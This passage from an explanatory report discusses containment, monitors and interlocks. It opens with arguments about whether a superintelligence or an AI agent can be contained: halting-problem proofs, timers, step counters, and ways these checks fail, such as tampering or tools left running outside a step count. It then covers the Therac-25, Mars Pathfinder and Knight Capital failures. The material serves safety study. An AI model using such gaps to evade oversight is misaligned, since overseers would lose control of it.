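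Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can stop the program and that, as Anderson required, it is tamper-proof and checks every relevant step. Checking every step is hard because there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system. Someone has to identify them all for the rule to cover every message.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, is impossible. They imagine a checker that could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They then describe a program that runs another program in isolation and carries out a harmful action if that one finishes. This program harms people exactly when the inner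 program stops, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex.

The proof about the checker is correct, but the conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and *lets it act when there isn't*. Switching the machine off after ten minutes would not qualify, because that would also stop harmless work. Never switching it on would not qualify either, although most people would probably call that containment.

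A timer can end a program without anyone having to predict what the program will do, but it may not prevent harm. Suppose the combined program has a limit of one million steps. If the inner program needs more than that, the timer ends the combined program before the harmful action. If the inner program needs only a thousand steps, the harmful action happens before the timer runs out. A monitor would do better, because the harmful action in the proof is a single named operation. The monitor could refuse that operation whenever it came up, without any information about whether the inner program would stop.

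The proof treats harm as a single operation, but in practice the same operation can be harmless or harmful. An email may be a routine reply or part of a fraud, and a monitor that detects only "send email" cannot distinguish the two. A timer must also be protected from tampering by the program, and it cannot retract what the program has already sent or stop a copy running elsewhere. These are serious obstacles to containing a very capable system, but they don't follow from the halting problem.

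The Max Planck Society publicised the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected to such readings in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The centre points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones, which they can write so that others can analyse them. Researchers have proved important properties of entire operating systems in this way. The centre also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, since its designers could build it not to.

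The argument still shows that nobody can build a checker that takes any program, always gives an answer before the program runs, and is always right about whether the program will cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this weaker reading when they discuss practice, where they expect approximate checks with a small but positive error rate. A checker that must never approve a harmful program has to reject some harmless ones, as the eBPF verifier does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a similar choice for AI systems, in which each containment method gives up generality, a bound on checking time, or an exact guarantee.

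CSER's point about design has also become harder to rely on, because developers now routinely build AI systems that write and run their own code. An AI *agent* is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that predicting whether such an agent will run a dangerous program is as hard as the halting problem. Their example, essentially the 2021 construction, is an agent that starts a tool, waits for it to finish, and then runs the dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but every known method can take impractically long. They also show that individually safe agents can be unsafe together.

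Limits on steps are still worth having. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each *token* (piece of text) it produces, so that computation always ends, but the loop that repeatedly calls the model may not. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains this problem and proposes a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. The counter makes it possible in principle to check the system's behaviour, though perhaps not in any reasonable time, and does not ensure that the behaviour is good. It also needs to cover the tools the system uses. If an agent is allowed fifty steps and the program it starts on step one never finishes, the count stays at one while that program keeps running.

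## Therac-25: a radiation machine without independent hardware interlocks

The kernel, Ethereum's gas counter and the eBPF verifier are all software, so a programming error can defeat any of them. When a program controls dangerous machinery, engineers often add an *interlock*, a device that blocks a dangerous action unless a physical condition is met. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven cuts the power when somebody opens the door. The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, relied mostly on its computer to block dangerous actions. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients.

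Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. They learned little about how AECL developed the software, except that one person wrote it over several years.

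### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. It treated tumours near the surface with the electrons themselves and deeper tumours with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much current, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam.

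| Turntable position | Equipment in the path of the beam | Intended beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that spread the beam, and an ion chamber that measures the dose | 5 to 25 million electronvolts (MeV), low current |
| X-ray | Target, filter and a different ion chamber | 25 MeV, about 100 times the current |
| Field light | A mirror and a lamp that show where the beam will fall, with no ion chamber | None |

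If the machine fired the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in one of the other positions, nothing would convert or weaken it, and the patient would receive a concentrated stream of electrons.

The earlier Therac-20 had the same two modes. AECL and the French company CGR based it on a machine that hospitals already used without a computer, and kept that machine's protective hardware. Separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other faults. If the software selected a dangerous combination of settings, these circuits kept the beam off.

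AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safety mechanisms of its earlier machines. Three small switches still sensed the turntable's position, but they only sent a three-bit code to the computer. The same computer moved the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

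### The editing fault

Several tasks in the Therac-25's software took turns on the processor and exchanged information through shared variables. Nothing prevented one task from changing a variable while another was still relying on the old value. This can cause a *race condition*, in which the result depends on the order in which the tasks' steps run.

Most treatments used X-rays, so operators sometimes typed "x" out of habit when they meant "e" for electron. If they corrected the mistake within about eight seconds, the following could happen:

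1. The operator types "x" and moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task marks the prescription as complete.
2. The set-up routine reads the mode, looks up the settings for an X-ray beam and starts to adjust a set of magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The routine should check for edits during this time. But it checks only while a certain flag is on, and it turns the flag off after the first of several short waits.
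4. The operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen before the magnets are ready.
5. Another task reads the new entry and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. The set-up routine finishes with the magnets, finds the prescription marked as complete and moves on without reading the mode again.

The screen now displayed an electron treatment and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam had X-ray settings. The software apparently did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings. The fault occurred only when operators typed quickly, so it became more likely as they gained experience.

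### A counter that returned to zero

The other known fault was in a safety check. Before a treatment, the operator could rotate the turntable to the field-light position to line up the patient, then press "set" to move it back. The software was meant to keep the beam off until the turntable was in the right place.

During this stage, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a variable on each pass. Another task read the variable and skipped the turntable check if the value was zero. The variable was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to 0. The software therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the field-light position.

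AECL corrected the software to store a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one. A watchdog timer, which resets a computer when its software stops responding, would not have helped with either fault, because the software kept responding.

### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The effect of a dose to a small area depends on the tissue. The doses below are later estimates.

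| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | The patient died of her cancer in November; she would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but probably much lower than in the 1987 case | The patient needed skin grafts and survived with minor disability |
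| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | The patient lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died of complications after five months |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads | The patient died after three weeks, with injuries to the brain |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads, instead of 86 | The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications from the overdose |

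Leveson and Turner attribute both Tyler overdoses to the editing fault and the last overdose of the series to the counter. They could not determine which errors caused the first three, although an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected the counter in the Hamilton case.

The Therac-25 had an automatic shut-off, but it triggered only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. In the Tyler cases, that was long enough for a fatal dose. No operator could have reacted sooner, so only a device that blocked the beam beforehand or cut it off after the first pulse could have protected these patients.

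### Why operators pressed "proceed"

At Tyler in March 1986, the operator corrected an "x" to an "e", saw the message "beam ready" and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that the error meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed.

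The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second beam struck him. He was alone in a shielded room. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door.

The overdose caused the low reading, because the ion chamber could not measure such a concentrated beam and registered far less than the true dose. A massive overdose therefore looked the same on the screen as the harmless underdoses that operators saw routinely. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days.

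The Therac-25 could stop a treatment in two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset, but after a "pause" the operator could resume by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment. Malfunction 54 caused only a pause. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. In her experience, pressing "P" had never hurt anyone. At Hamilton, the operator pressed it four times, and the display showed "no dose" after each attempt. A technician then found nothing wrong, and staff treated six more patients that day.

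More careful operators might not have done much better, because the display did not distinguish the dangerous pause from the harmless ones. Leveson argues in *The Therac-25* (2017) that relying on operators to catch errors in this situation is unrealistic. She recommends making it easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one. The Therac-25 instead let operators turn the beam back on after an unexplained fault with one press of the "P" key. According to *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, the two Tyler deaths happened partly because the machine did not shut itself down permanently after detecting that something was very wrong.

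### The manufacturer's denials

After the first overdose, the physicist at the Marietta hospital asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the turntable's position switches. It improved the switches and told hospitals that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it admitted in its own report that it could not be sure of the cause.

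The physicist at the Yakima hospital later wrote that this number was one reason he and his colleagues did not believe their first patient had received an overdose. AECL also wrote to them that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although by then it had known about the Hamilton injury for seven months.

After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital returned the machine to use on 7 April 1986, and the second Tyler overdose followed four days later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once and worked through the treatment again with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually reproduced Malfunction 54 by editing the prescription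 quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

Finding the editing fault took ten months, even though patients felt their injuries at once. Each hospital knew only about its own case, and AECL told the hospitals there were no other cases, although it had reports from several of them.

### The corrections

As an immediate remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals in April 1986, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch underneath in the open position. This stopped operators from making the quick edit but left the counter unchanged. The letter gave no reason for the change, and the FDA made AECL send another.

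The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and required a plan of corrections. AECL and the FDA were still revising the plan when the counter fault injured the second Yakima patient. In February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to suspend routine treatment with the machine, which lasted until August.

The final plan included corrections for both known faults, clearer error messages and a rule that any interruption related to the dose would suspend the treatment, so that operators had to enter all the settings again. It also added hardware:

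- **Single-pulse shutdown.** A separate circuit cut off the beam after one pulse above a fixed level, without waiting for the software.
- **Turntable interlock.** A circuit kept the beam off if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. A position sensor separate from the three switches let operators see where the turntable was.
- **Magnet interlock.** Another interlock made sure that the target and filter were in place for X-ray treatment.

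A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November. The sensor might have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but perhaps not the two at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam settings were wrong.

A later safety analysis found four hazardous functions that the plan had not covered: spreading the electron beam, choosing its energy, shutting it off and calibrating the dose. An outside consultant inspected the code for these functions and found no path that would make any of them fail. But the code for the first two was so complex that the inspection gave little confidence in it, so AECL decided to add interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Interlocks are useful partly because they are simple enough to check. Anderson had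 similarly objected to the complexity of the GCOS III supervisor.

### Why the Therac-20 did not injure patients

The Therac-20 also had the editing fault. At the University of Chicago, Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain sequences of edits caused the failures. The students had triggered the fault by making unusual mistakes and correcting them in unusual ways. Each time, the protective circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt.

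The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared the software error but differed in their hardware protection, so comparing them is close to a controlled comparison. They also differed in other ways, but the Therac-20's blown fuses show that its hardware protected against the same error that killed patients at Tyler.

A limit is *independent* of a program if an error in the program cannot disable the limit. The Therac-20's circuits met this condition for the editing fault. They worked without anyone knowing that the fault existed, and they would have worked just as well against a different error that led to the same dangerous beam. The Therac-25's position check was not independent, because it was part of the same program and used the same shared variables. MIT's batch system had a similar weakness, because a faulty job could overwrite the routine meant to end it.

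The new single-pulse circuit was only partly independent. It worked without the software but needed an ion chamber, and the field-light position had none. An AECL manager maintained that the changes already planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but the FDA still insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable.

Hardware protection can also hide a software fault. The Therac-20's fuses had been blowing since the university acquired the machine, but nobody had traced this to the software because the blown fuses were only an inconvenience. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's safety record was not evidence that those routines were safe without its hardware protection.

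### What an interlock cannot stop

An interlock can block a dangerous state only if its designers have identified that state and given the interlock a way to sense it. AECL's designers expected no beam in the field-light position, so they did not put an ion chamber there, and the machine could not measure the dose when a beam came on. Limits built into AI chips can likewise respond only to what their circuits can measure.

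Some harmful treatments do not trigger hardware limits. Therac-25 users complained of problems that reduced doses by 10 to 30 percent. A circuit that cuts off the beam above a fixed level would not respond to an underdose, which may leave a tumour alive. It also would not respond if a doctor prescribed the wrong treatment and the machine delivered it exactly.

Leveson's 2017 article makes this limitation look more serious. She writes that almost all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, where the software did what its designers had specified. The Therac-25's coding errors were unusual. Designers who overlook a hazard when specifying the software may well overlook it when specifying the interlocks. Leveson also found that engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software, or putting the remaining hardware under software control. Radiation overdoses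 of this type were still occurring, in some cases after operators had been unable to see or respond to error messages.

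## Mars Pathfinder: an automatic reset and a repair from Earth

When NASA's Mars Pathfinder was about to land on Mars on 4 July 1997, a command from Earth took eleven minutes to reach it (NASA, 2013). Even an instant response to a fault would have arrived about 22 minutes after the fault began, because signals had to travel both ways. The spacecraft therefore had to deal with faults by itself at first, and engineers looked for the cause afterwards.

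In mid-July, the lander's computer began to reset itself unexpectedly. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that ran the mission, traced the resets to one setting in the software and changed it by radio. The most detailed account comes from the leader of the flight software team, Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*

### The lock and the missed deadline

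A single processor controlled the whole spacecraft. It ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system from Wind River Systems for machines that must respond on time. The programmers divided the flight software into tasks and gave each one a priority. VxWorks runs the highest-priority task that is ready, pausing any lower-priority task to do so. Unlike an ordinary process on Linux, a low-priority task may get no processor time while more important tasks are busy.

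The computer exchanged data with the instruments over a shared link, the bus, in cycles of 0.125 seconds. Three tasks are important here:

| Task | Work | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Bus-scheduling task | Sets up the next cycle's exchanges | Highest, apart from one task belonging to VxWorks |
| Distribution task | Passes on the data that has just arrived | Third, after the task for entry and landing |
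| Weather task | Handles the weather instrument's data | Near the bottom |

Most tasks read the new data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data as messages, through a VxWorks service that kept a list of what each task was waiting for. A *lock* protected that list. Only one task can hold a lock at a time, and any other task that needs it has to wait. Locks prevent race conditions like the one in the Therac-25.

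But a lock can also make a high-priority task wait for a low-priority one. The wait is usually brief, because the low-priority task soon releases the lock. In a *priority inversion*, medium-priority tasks keep the low-priority task from running, so it cannot release the lock, and the high-priority task has to wait for all of them. The order of events below follows Reeves, but the times are invented.

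| Time in the cycle (invented) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 ms | The weather task takes the lock. It needs 2 ms to finish with the list. |
| 11 ms | A medium-priority task becomes ready. VxWorks pauses the weather task, which still holds the lock. |
| 40 ms | The bus finishes its exchanges, and the distribution task starts. |
| 45 ms | The distribution task needs the lock to send new weather data, so it has to wait. |
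| 45 to 110 ms | Medium-priority tasks use the processor. The weather task gets no time. |
| 110 ms | The bus-scheduling task starts, finds that the distribution task has not finished, and declares an error. |

The weather task needed only one more millisecond. The distribution task had a higher priority than the medium-priority tasks, but it could not run while it waited for the lock.

### What each reset cost

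The spacecraft responded to this error by resetting its computer, which restarted all the hardware and software and stopped any commands from Earth in progress. Data already collected stayed in memory as long as the power stayed on, but the lander did not carry out the rest of that day's activities until the next day.

Associated Press' *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported a second reset in just over three days, which interrupted the transmission of a panoramic picture. A JPL spokeswoman compared Pathfinder's computer to a personal computer given too many things to do at once. As a temporary remedy, controllers scheduled activities one after another. This was sensible even without a diagnosis, because running fewer tasks at once left fewer chances for medium-priority work to delay the weather task, but it also limited what the lander could do at the same time. Aviation Week's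 *Pathfinder Team* counts three resets in all.

A reset was a severe response to a delay of a fraction of a second. The weather task would probably have released the lock as soon as the other tasks paused. But the bus-scheduling task could not determine why the deadline had passed, and a reset would also have cleared more serious faults, such as memory errors caused by radiation.

### Watchdog timers

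Many computers that run unattended have a *watchdog timer*, a counter that resets the computer unless working software restarts the count in time. For example, the counter might run down from two seconds while the software sets it back to two every second. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog's circuit resets the processor without relying on the software. Designers have to choose the time limit carefully, because a short one can reset a computer that is merely busy, and a long one leaves a frozen computer out of action for longer.

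Designers also have to choose which code restarts the watchdog's counter. If the routine that handles timer interrupts does it, a program can loop forever without causing a reset, because the interrupts continue during the loop. If the main program does it, the watchdog detects that loop but may miss a separate task that has stopped. It is better to have a supervising task restart the counter only when every important task has reported finishing its latest work, although this still won't detect a task that reports on time but produces wrong results.

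Pathfinder's deadline check was a watchdog in a broad sense, but it was software that checked whether a particular task had finished. A simpler watchdog could have missed the inversion, because the processor was still working and the bus-scheduling task still started on time in every cycle. If that task had only restarted a counter, the counter would never have reached zero. But a check that runs on the same processor as everything else stops working if the processor freezes.

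A reset clears a fault that exists only in the computer's temporary state. If the cause survives the reset, as a damaged file read at start-up would, the computer can reset, fail and reset again forever. To prevent this, designers can have the computer count its resets in memory that a reset doesn't erase. After three in a row, for instance, it could start an older version of its software, or a minimal one that only waits for instructions.

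Each reset on Pathfinder ended the current inversion but restarted the same software with the same setting, so the fault could return whenever the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy enough.

### Reproducing the fault on Earth

JPL's engineers repeatedly ran the same activities on a copy of the system in their laboratory. One of them, David Cummings, had built a recorder into the flight software to find an earlier bug in VxWorks. It continuously recorded events such as interrupts and the use of messages, and kept the most recent ones. When the bus-scheduling task detected a missed deadline, it stopped the recorder and saved its contents. The lander could not send such a large record to Earth, but the laboratory copy could produce one without any change to the software.

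Reeves says in *Priority Inversion*, a shorter account from 1999, that the team reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and identified the most likely correction in less than 18 hours. AECL's engineers had needed outside help to reproduce the Therac-25's editing fault, but the Pathfinder team had the commands they had sent to the lander, and the recording showed the order in which the tasks had run.

Some faults never reappear, even with good tools. *Haven't found that software glitch, Toyota?* (Cummings, 2010) describes another Pathfinder bug from before launch. A simple calculation that should always have given an even number failed its check once, and the team could not reproduce the failure in many thousands of attempts. They guessed that an interrupt had arrived at exactly the wrong microsecond and that VxWorks had then lost track of an arithmetic carry, and they found that bug in the operating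 system's code. Finding it required someone to write a check for a result that seemed impossible and someone else to take a single failure seriously.

The team had also seen the reset fault before landing, but could not reproduce it and gave it a lower priority than the landing software. Reeves explains that their tests before launch had not covered use as heavy as that on Mars, where data rates were higher than expected and the lander did proportionally more science.

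### Changing one setting on Mars

VxWorks already had a remedy called *priority inheritance*, in which a task holding a lock takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. In the timeline, the weather task would rise to the distribution task's priority at 45 ms, run for 1 ms, release the lock and return to its own priority. The distribution task could then continue at 46 ms and finish well before the check at 110 ms.

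Wind River had left this option off for this lock to make the service faster. JPL's programmers had protected several other parts of the flight software against priority inversion, but they missed this lock because it was inside a VxWorks service. Tindell writes in *Re: What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* that the same fault had already occurred in many projects. He adds that Windows NT, which some engineers were then choosing for critical systems, had no priority inheritance. It instead changed the priorities of randomly selected tasks so that an inversion might eventually clear.

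The engineers could turn the option on by changing one variable, but that variable applied to every lock of this type created afterwards, and they had no easy way to change only the faulty one. They therefore had to find out whether the change would slow the computer down or disturb other tasks. Wind River concluded that the effect on speed would be minimal, and that the service would behave as before provided only one task ever waited for a given message source, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL then tested the whole system extensively before changing anything on Mars.

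To install the change, the team sent the differences between the software on the lander and the new version. A program on board validated them and applied them to the stored copy. In-flight changes were normal at JPL, partly because missions often launched before all their software was ready. Two weeks before landing, controllers had loaded improvements onto Sojourner, the small rover that Pathfinder carried. They shut the rover off, turned it back on with the new software and had it check its own devices (Sirota, 1997).

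### How other accounts differ

Most people know this story from *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), an email summarizing a talk by David Wilner of Wind River. Reeves replied eight days later. The two accounts describe the same priority inversion but disagree on much of the rest.

| Question | Jones | Reeves |
|---|---|---|
| What started the reset? | A watchdog timer | The bus-scheduling task's deadline check |
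| What did a reset cost? | Data | The rest of the day's activities, but no collected data |
| Why was priority inheritance off? | Engineers thought it would take too much time | JPL overlooked a default setting |
| What happened to the earlier warnings? | Engineers dismissed them as a probable hardware glitch | The team remembered them but ran out of time |
| Why were debugging tools on board? | A fortunate decision | A deliberate policy of flying the software they had tested |
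| How did JPL make the change? | With a short program run by an interpreter on the lander | Through the usual patching process |

Reeves is the better source on how the software worked, because he was responsible for it, while Jones was reporting a talk by Wilner, who worked for another company. Reeves caused part of the confusion himself. When Wilner consulted him before the talk, he couldn't find his notes, answered from memory and got details wrong. His judgement that the team "had our priorities right" before landing is harder to accept on his word alone, since he was defending his own decisions, but it fits the successful landing and the little damage the resets did.

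The July press report also supports his account of the data. McHale (1997), in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, cites a JPL engineer as saying that NASA raised the priority of the delayed task and adjusted others. This may loosely describe priority inheritance, which temporarily raises a task's priority. Woehr (1999), in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves*, dates the first resets to 27 September, but McHale had reported the resets and the repair by 1 September.

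### Why the repair was possible

The engineers could take their time because, after a reset, the lander was safe on the ground, still had its data and could wait a day for new instructions. They would not have had that time with an unfinished radiation treatment or a falling spacecraft. JPL had designed and tested the software to continue through several resets during the descent through the atmosphere. JPL had also built in a way to resume an interrupted activity after a reset, but didn't use it until later in the mission.

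The lander also had two copies of its control software, and the engineers could replace either one from Earth. Woehr writes that they always kept one original so that they would have a clean version to start from. This created a risk that the computer would start the old software by mistake. On landing day, about ten minutes before the engineers would have lost the chance to intervene, a message made them suspect that this had happened. The lander was not set up to report its version number, and they did not want to order a restart just before entry unless they were certain.

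Every correction had to arrive by radio, and the computer that ran the faulty tasks also operated the radio. The engineers could still send a correction because the radio worked again after each reset. If the fault had made the computer reset every few seconds, before it could receive a command, they might have had the right correction and no way to install it. They had prepared for a broken receiver by giving the lander instructions for a 60-day mission on its own, including releasing the rover, but they could not have repaired its software in that case.

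The repaired lander lasted nearly three times its planned 30 days. According to JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission*, the lander's last successful transmission ended at 3:23 a.m. California time on 27 September 1997. Its battery had run down, and JPL could no longer reach the computer to make changes.

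## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of trading that nobody could stop

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began buying and selling shares by mistake when the market opened. The Pathfinder engineers could look for the cause of the resets while the lander sat safely on Mars, but Knight's staff had to look for the cause while the trading continued. In about 45 minutes, the software made more than 4 million trades, on which Knight lost over $460 million.

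The most detailed account of that morning is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. SMARS split a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders. For example, it might split an order for 1,000 shares into ten child orders of 100 and send them to several exchanges.

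SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a count of the shares traded for each parent order to determine when the order was complete and stop sending child orders. In 2005, Knight moved that count to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would not stop when an order was complete.

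In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

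On seven servers, the flag started the new code, which worked correctly, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Given an order for 1,000 shares, Power Peg would send ten child orders of 100 shares each and then keep sending more. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer's order was complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. In effect, Power Peg was in an endless loop, and each pass could make a trade with somebody outside the firm.

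Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code, but they led to trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The code made an average of almost 19,000 trades for each customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second.

### Detection, diagnosis and stopping

The earliest warning came an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for the early trading session, and from 8:01 a.m. Knight's computers generated 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails went to a group of employees, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, much as the Therac-25's operators had stopped paying attention to its malfunction messages. If staff had detected the problem then, they could have prevented the whole loss by correcting the eighth server.

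Detection worked better after the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit almost at once. But the monitoring program did not display the limit or raise an alert, and when trading was heavy it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

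Staff then failed to diagnose the problem. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these trades had come from. Nobody checked the 97 emails, which named the faulty function.

At some point, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a sudden fault because it usually restores a version that worked. The fault had begun with the new release, but the problem was on the server that the release had missed. Orders were still arriving with the flag, which triggered Power Peg in the old code, so the other seven servers started running it too. Removing the new code would have done no harm if staff had first blocked the flagged orders. The SEC order does not give the time of the removal, so it is unclear how much of the loss it caused.

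Knight failed to stop SMARS for 45 minutes. It had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and its technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. Disconnecting it was a serious decision, because customers' orders would have gone unfilled and SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. But the staff could have disconnected it without first diagnosing the fault. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting SMARS five minutes after the market opened would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Operators of AI agents face the same choice after an alert, between stopping the agent and investigating while it runs.

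### What the stop could not undo

When the orders ended, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a *short position* of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and still had to obtain.

Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, it was involved in more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by buying will probably have to sell for less later. The final loss therefore also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions, so the average loss per minute is only a rough measure. Meanwhile, other investors bought or sold at better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

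Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and merged with it the following year. Knight also paid $12 million to settle charges brought by the SEC, which described the case as its first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### Pre-trade limits

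The regulator had adopted that rule in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight's software failed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that limit their financial risk. These include *pre-trade limits*, which block an order before it reaches the market. Some check for errors, such as an unreasonable price or size or a likely duplicate. Others block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital threshold.

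Knight checked orders for errors, but mostly before they reached SMARS. The customers' orders were correct when they passed those checks, and SMARS then created the faulty ones. Anderson's requirement that a mechanism check every access also applies here, because a check can catch only errors that occur before it. Comparing the number of shares entering and leaving SMARS would have shown that an order for 1,000 shares had produced orders for many more. SMARS had one price check, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212.

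A capital threshold has to count orders that are still waiting at an exchange. Suppose a firm sets its threshold at $100 million, holds $70 million of shares and has orders for another $25 million waiting. A new order for $10 million would bring the total to $105 million if all the orders went through, so the control should block it. Knight's position limits did not count waiting orders, and it had no firm-wide threshold that could block orders. At the average rate of the faulty trading, a $100 million threshold would have ended it after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million.

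Knight had the technology to stop trading automatically, and one of its trading groups used it to shut down strategies when their results passed a limit. In October 2011, another part of the firm lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. Knight corrected the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. When it reviewed its compliance with the new rule, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

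However well pre-trade limits are engineered, a lower threshold stops a fault sooner but blocks more legitimate large orders, and a losing strategy that stays within the limits can keep trading all day.

### Trading kill switches in Europe

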